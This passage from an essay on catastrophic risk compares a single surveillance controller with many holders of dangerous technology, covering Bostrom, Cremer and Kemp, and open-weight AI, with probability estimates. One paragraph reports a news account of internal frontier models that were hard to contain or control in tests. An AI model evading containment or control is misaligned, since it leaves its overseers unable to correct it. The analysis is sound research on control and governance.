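Other critics dispute the starting point of the comparison between one controller and many holders. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that research on human extinction should count "response risk", the chance that measures against a danger do harm themselves. Governments in an emergency tend to seize powers and hide how they use them, which Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly widened its surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

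The main example is nuclear weapons. The United States responded to the danger by increasing secrecy and giving the president sole authority to launch an attack. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later. The case shows that a democracy can give one person the power to cause a catastrophe and keep that arrangement for generations. No president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so the case doesn't show that concentrated control leads to catastrophe.

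Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found more deaths where governments had used more emergency powers, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This could mean that the powers do harm, or that governments use them when things are already going badly in ways the study did not measure. Cremer and Kemp also point out that the organisations best placed to watch everyone are armies, powerful states and huge technology firms, which create many of the dangers themselves. In the example, the controller might therefore be the most dangerous of the original holders, and it would no longer have rivals.

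They would rather stop dangerous technologies directly, through bans that citizens' assemblies had discussed and approved. They cite weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon. A 1976 treaty seems to have largely ended its military use, but the weapon was easy to give up because it had never worked very well. Citizens' assemblies could make a ban more legitimate and harder to abuse, but someone would still have to enforce it on a country that refused to take part.

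Belén Liedo Fernández and Jon Rueda, in *In defence of posthuman vulnerability* (2021), separate the vulnerability that all people share from the extra exposure that some have because of their circumstances. The distinction matters for central control because surveillance does not harm everyone equally. If surveillance software wrongly flags a million innocent people, minorities and political opponents will probably be overrepresented among them, so the average harm across the population can hide a very large harm to those groups.

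In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether the political scientist Nathan Sears's proposed security policy for the survival of humanity as a whole would protect humanity or extend the reach of power across the globe. Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures become more severe only in proportion to the threat. That defends what Bostrom wrote, but the people in charge of the controller would also decide how large the threat was, and they would have a motive to exaggerate it.

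### Dividing the controller's power

Bostrom proposes a safeguard against abuse that he calls structured transparency, in which several independent bodies must all approve the system's use. He thinks cryptography and machine learning could make a system both effective and "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but he leaves open how likely this is in practice.

Dividing authority can help a great deal if the bodies are independent. If each of three bodies has a 5 per cent chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, and all three must consent, the yearly chance that abusers control the system is about one in 8,000. But if each body also has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in an emergency, the system would fail to act in about 14 per cent of emergencies. Letting any two of the three decide cuts that failure rate to 0.7 per cent, but it also raises the yearly risk of abuse to 0.7 per cent,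 which is higher than in the opening example.

Independence is also hard to keep. If a single political movement had a 0.4 per cent chance per year of capturing all three bodies together, requiring their joint consent would not reduce that risk. A body can also fail as a check by agreeing too readily. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that authorises foreign-intelligence surveillance refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications. Officials may have amended or withdrawn weak applications beforehand, but the figure is still not encouraging. Enforcement is a further problem, because cryptographic keys can lock a database but can't make armed police obey a court.

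The quick passage of the Patriot Act supports Bostrom's worry that governments would build a worse system in a panic if nobody had built a careful one beforehand. If there were a 30 per cent chance that an attack in the next fifty years would lead governments to build a crude surveillance system, and a 20 per cent chance that such a system would become a lasting tyranny, the risk of tyranny would be 6 per cent. A careful system with a 5 per cent risk would be slightly better, but only if it entirely prevented the crude one. If the chance of such an attack were only 20 per cent, doing nothing would be better, with a risk of 4 per cent. The careful system also might not stay careful, because frightened governments would find it easier to remove the safeguards from a working system than to build a new one.

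Another option is to give the controller power only until defences improve. In the earlier example, the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade. With the leakage and risk of abuse assumed above, a controller that took over for the first ten years would reduce the total risk over all future time only from about 13.4 to 12.8 per cent. It would also have to give up its power on time. Roman dictators traditionally served for at most six months, until Sulla took the office without a time limit and Julius Caesar was later appointed for life.

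### Private control of AI

Companies, as well as governments, can be controllers. If a few companies have AI systems far stronger than anyone else's, their managers decide who may use those systems and for what.

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues against central control in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a November 2026 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*. He describes a dissident who needs help overnight to plan a protest. If she uses a company's closed model, the company can read her questions, and a government could demand them or a spy could steal them. She also may not have a credit card that the company accepts. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, nobody else sees what she asks. His foundation has trained activists to use AI for investigations, apps that help the families of political prisoners, and ways to communicate when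 a government cuts off the internet.

Gladstein admits that models small enough to run on a phone are still too weak to power the assistants activists need. Authoritarian governments can also download open models, and they have far more computers to run them on. Still, his dissident seems to need privacy most, and she could probably plan a protest with a model well behind the frontier. A rule that restricted only models with dangerous skills in biology or hacking would therefore harm her less than a general ban on open weights. If citizens needed models as strong as the government's to resist it, it would be much harder to restrict dangerous models without weakening that resistance.

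Companies may also choose to release less. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

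Keeping a model inside the company would stop outsiders from misusing it and would leave fewer copies to steal. But it would give the company the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about, and outsiders would know less about what the model could do. A company that used such a model to build the next one could move further ahead without the public noticing.

Several companies at the frontier could check one another, but each is also one more group that might try to seize power. If there is only one company, and it has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of trying and would succeed, the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent. With three such companies, the yearly chance of an attempt is about 1.5 per cent, so the world is safer than with one only if the other companies or the government would defeat more than two thirds of attempts. With ten companies, the share rises to more than nine tenths.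 Competition is therefore a safeguard only if rivals can detect an attempt in advance and have the means to stop it, which is a reason to give outside auditors and governments access to internal models even if the public has none.

### What each side must believe

The opening example can show how bad an abuse would have to be before the crowd became the better choice. The table varies the controller's risk and keeps the crowd's yearly risk at 1 per cent and leakage at 20 per cent.

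| Basis for the controller's risk of abuse | Yearly risk | Crowd is better if abuse is worse than devastation by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caplan's 25 per cent, spread over 1,000 years | 0.03% | 28 |
| Twentieth-century states, counted equally | 0.08% | 10 |
| The same states, weighted by population | 0.4% | 2 |
| The opening example | 0.5% | 1.6 |

Supporters of central control must therefore believe that abuse is rary or that people could end it within a few decades. They must also believe that having many holders is dangerous. If the yearly risk from many holders were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, every factor in the last column would be ten times smaller. Central control would then be the worse choice even at the lowest estimate of abuse, if the controller's tyranny were three times as bad as devastation.

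Opponents of central control can accept that the crowd is dangerous and still object if they think abuse by the controller is likely or very hard to reverse. Someone who counts all the generations that might live under a permanent tyranny could judge it thousands of times worse than devastation, and then none of the estimates in the table would be low enough to justify central control. But that person also has to count the generations who would never live if the crowd caused human extinction.

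Someone who cares mainly about permanent losses needs to know how often each kind of catastrophe becomes permanent. Suppose that one in ten of the crowd's disasters would end in extinction, or in a collapse from which nobody recovers. The crowd's yearly risk of permanent loss is then 0.1 per cent. Under a controller, people who obtained the technology through leaks would still pose a yearly risk of 0.02 per cent. A controller with a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of abuse would therefore be safer only if no more than about one abuse in six became permanent. Every large tyranny so far has ended or softened, but each had neighbours and a leader who could die, which may not be true of a central controller.
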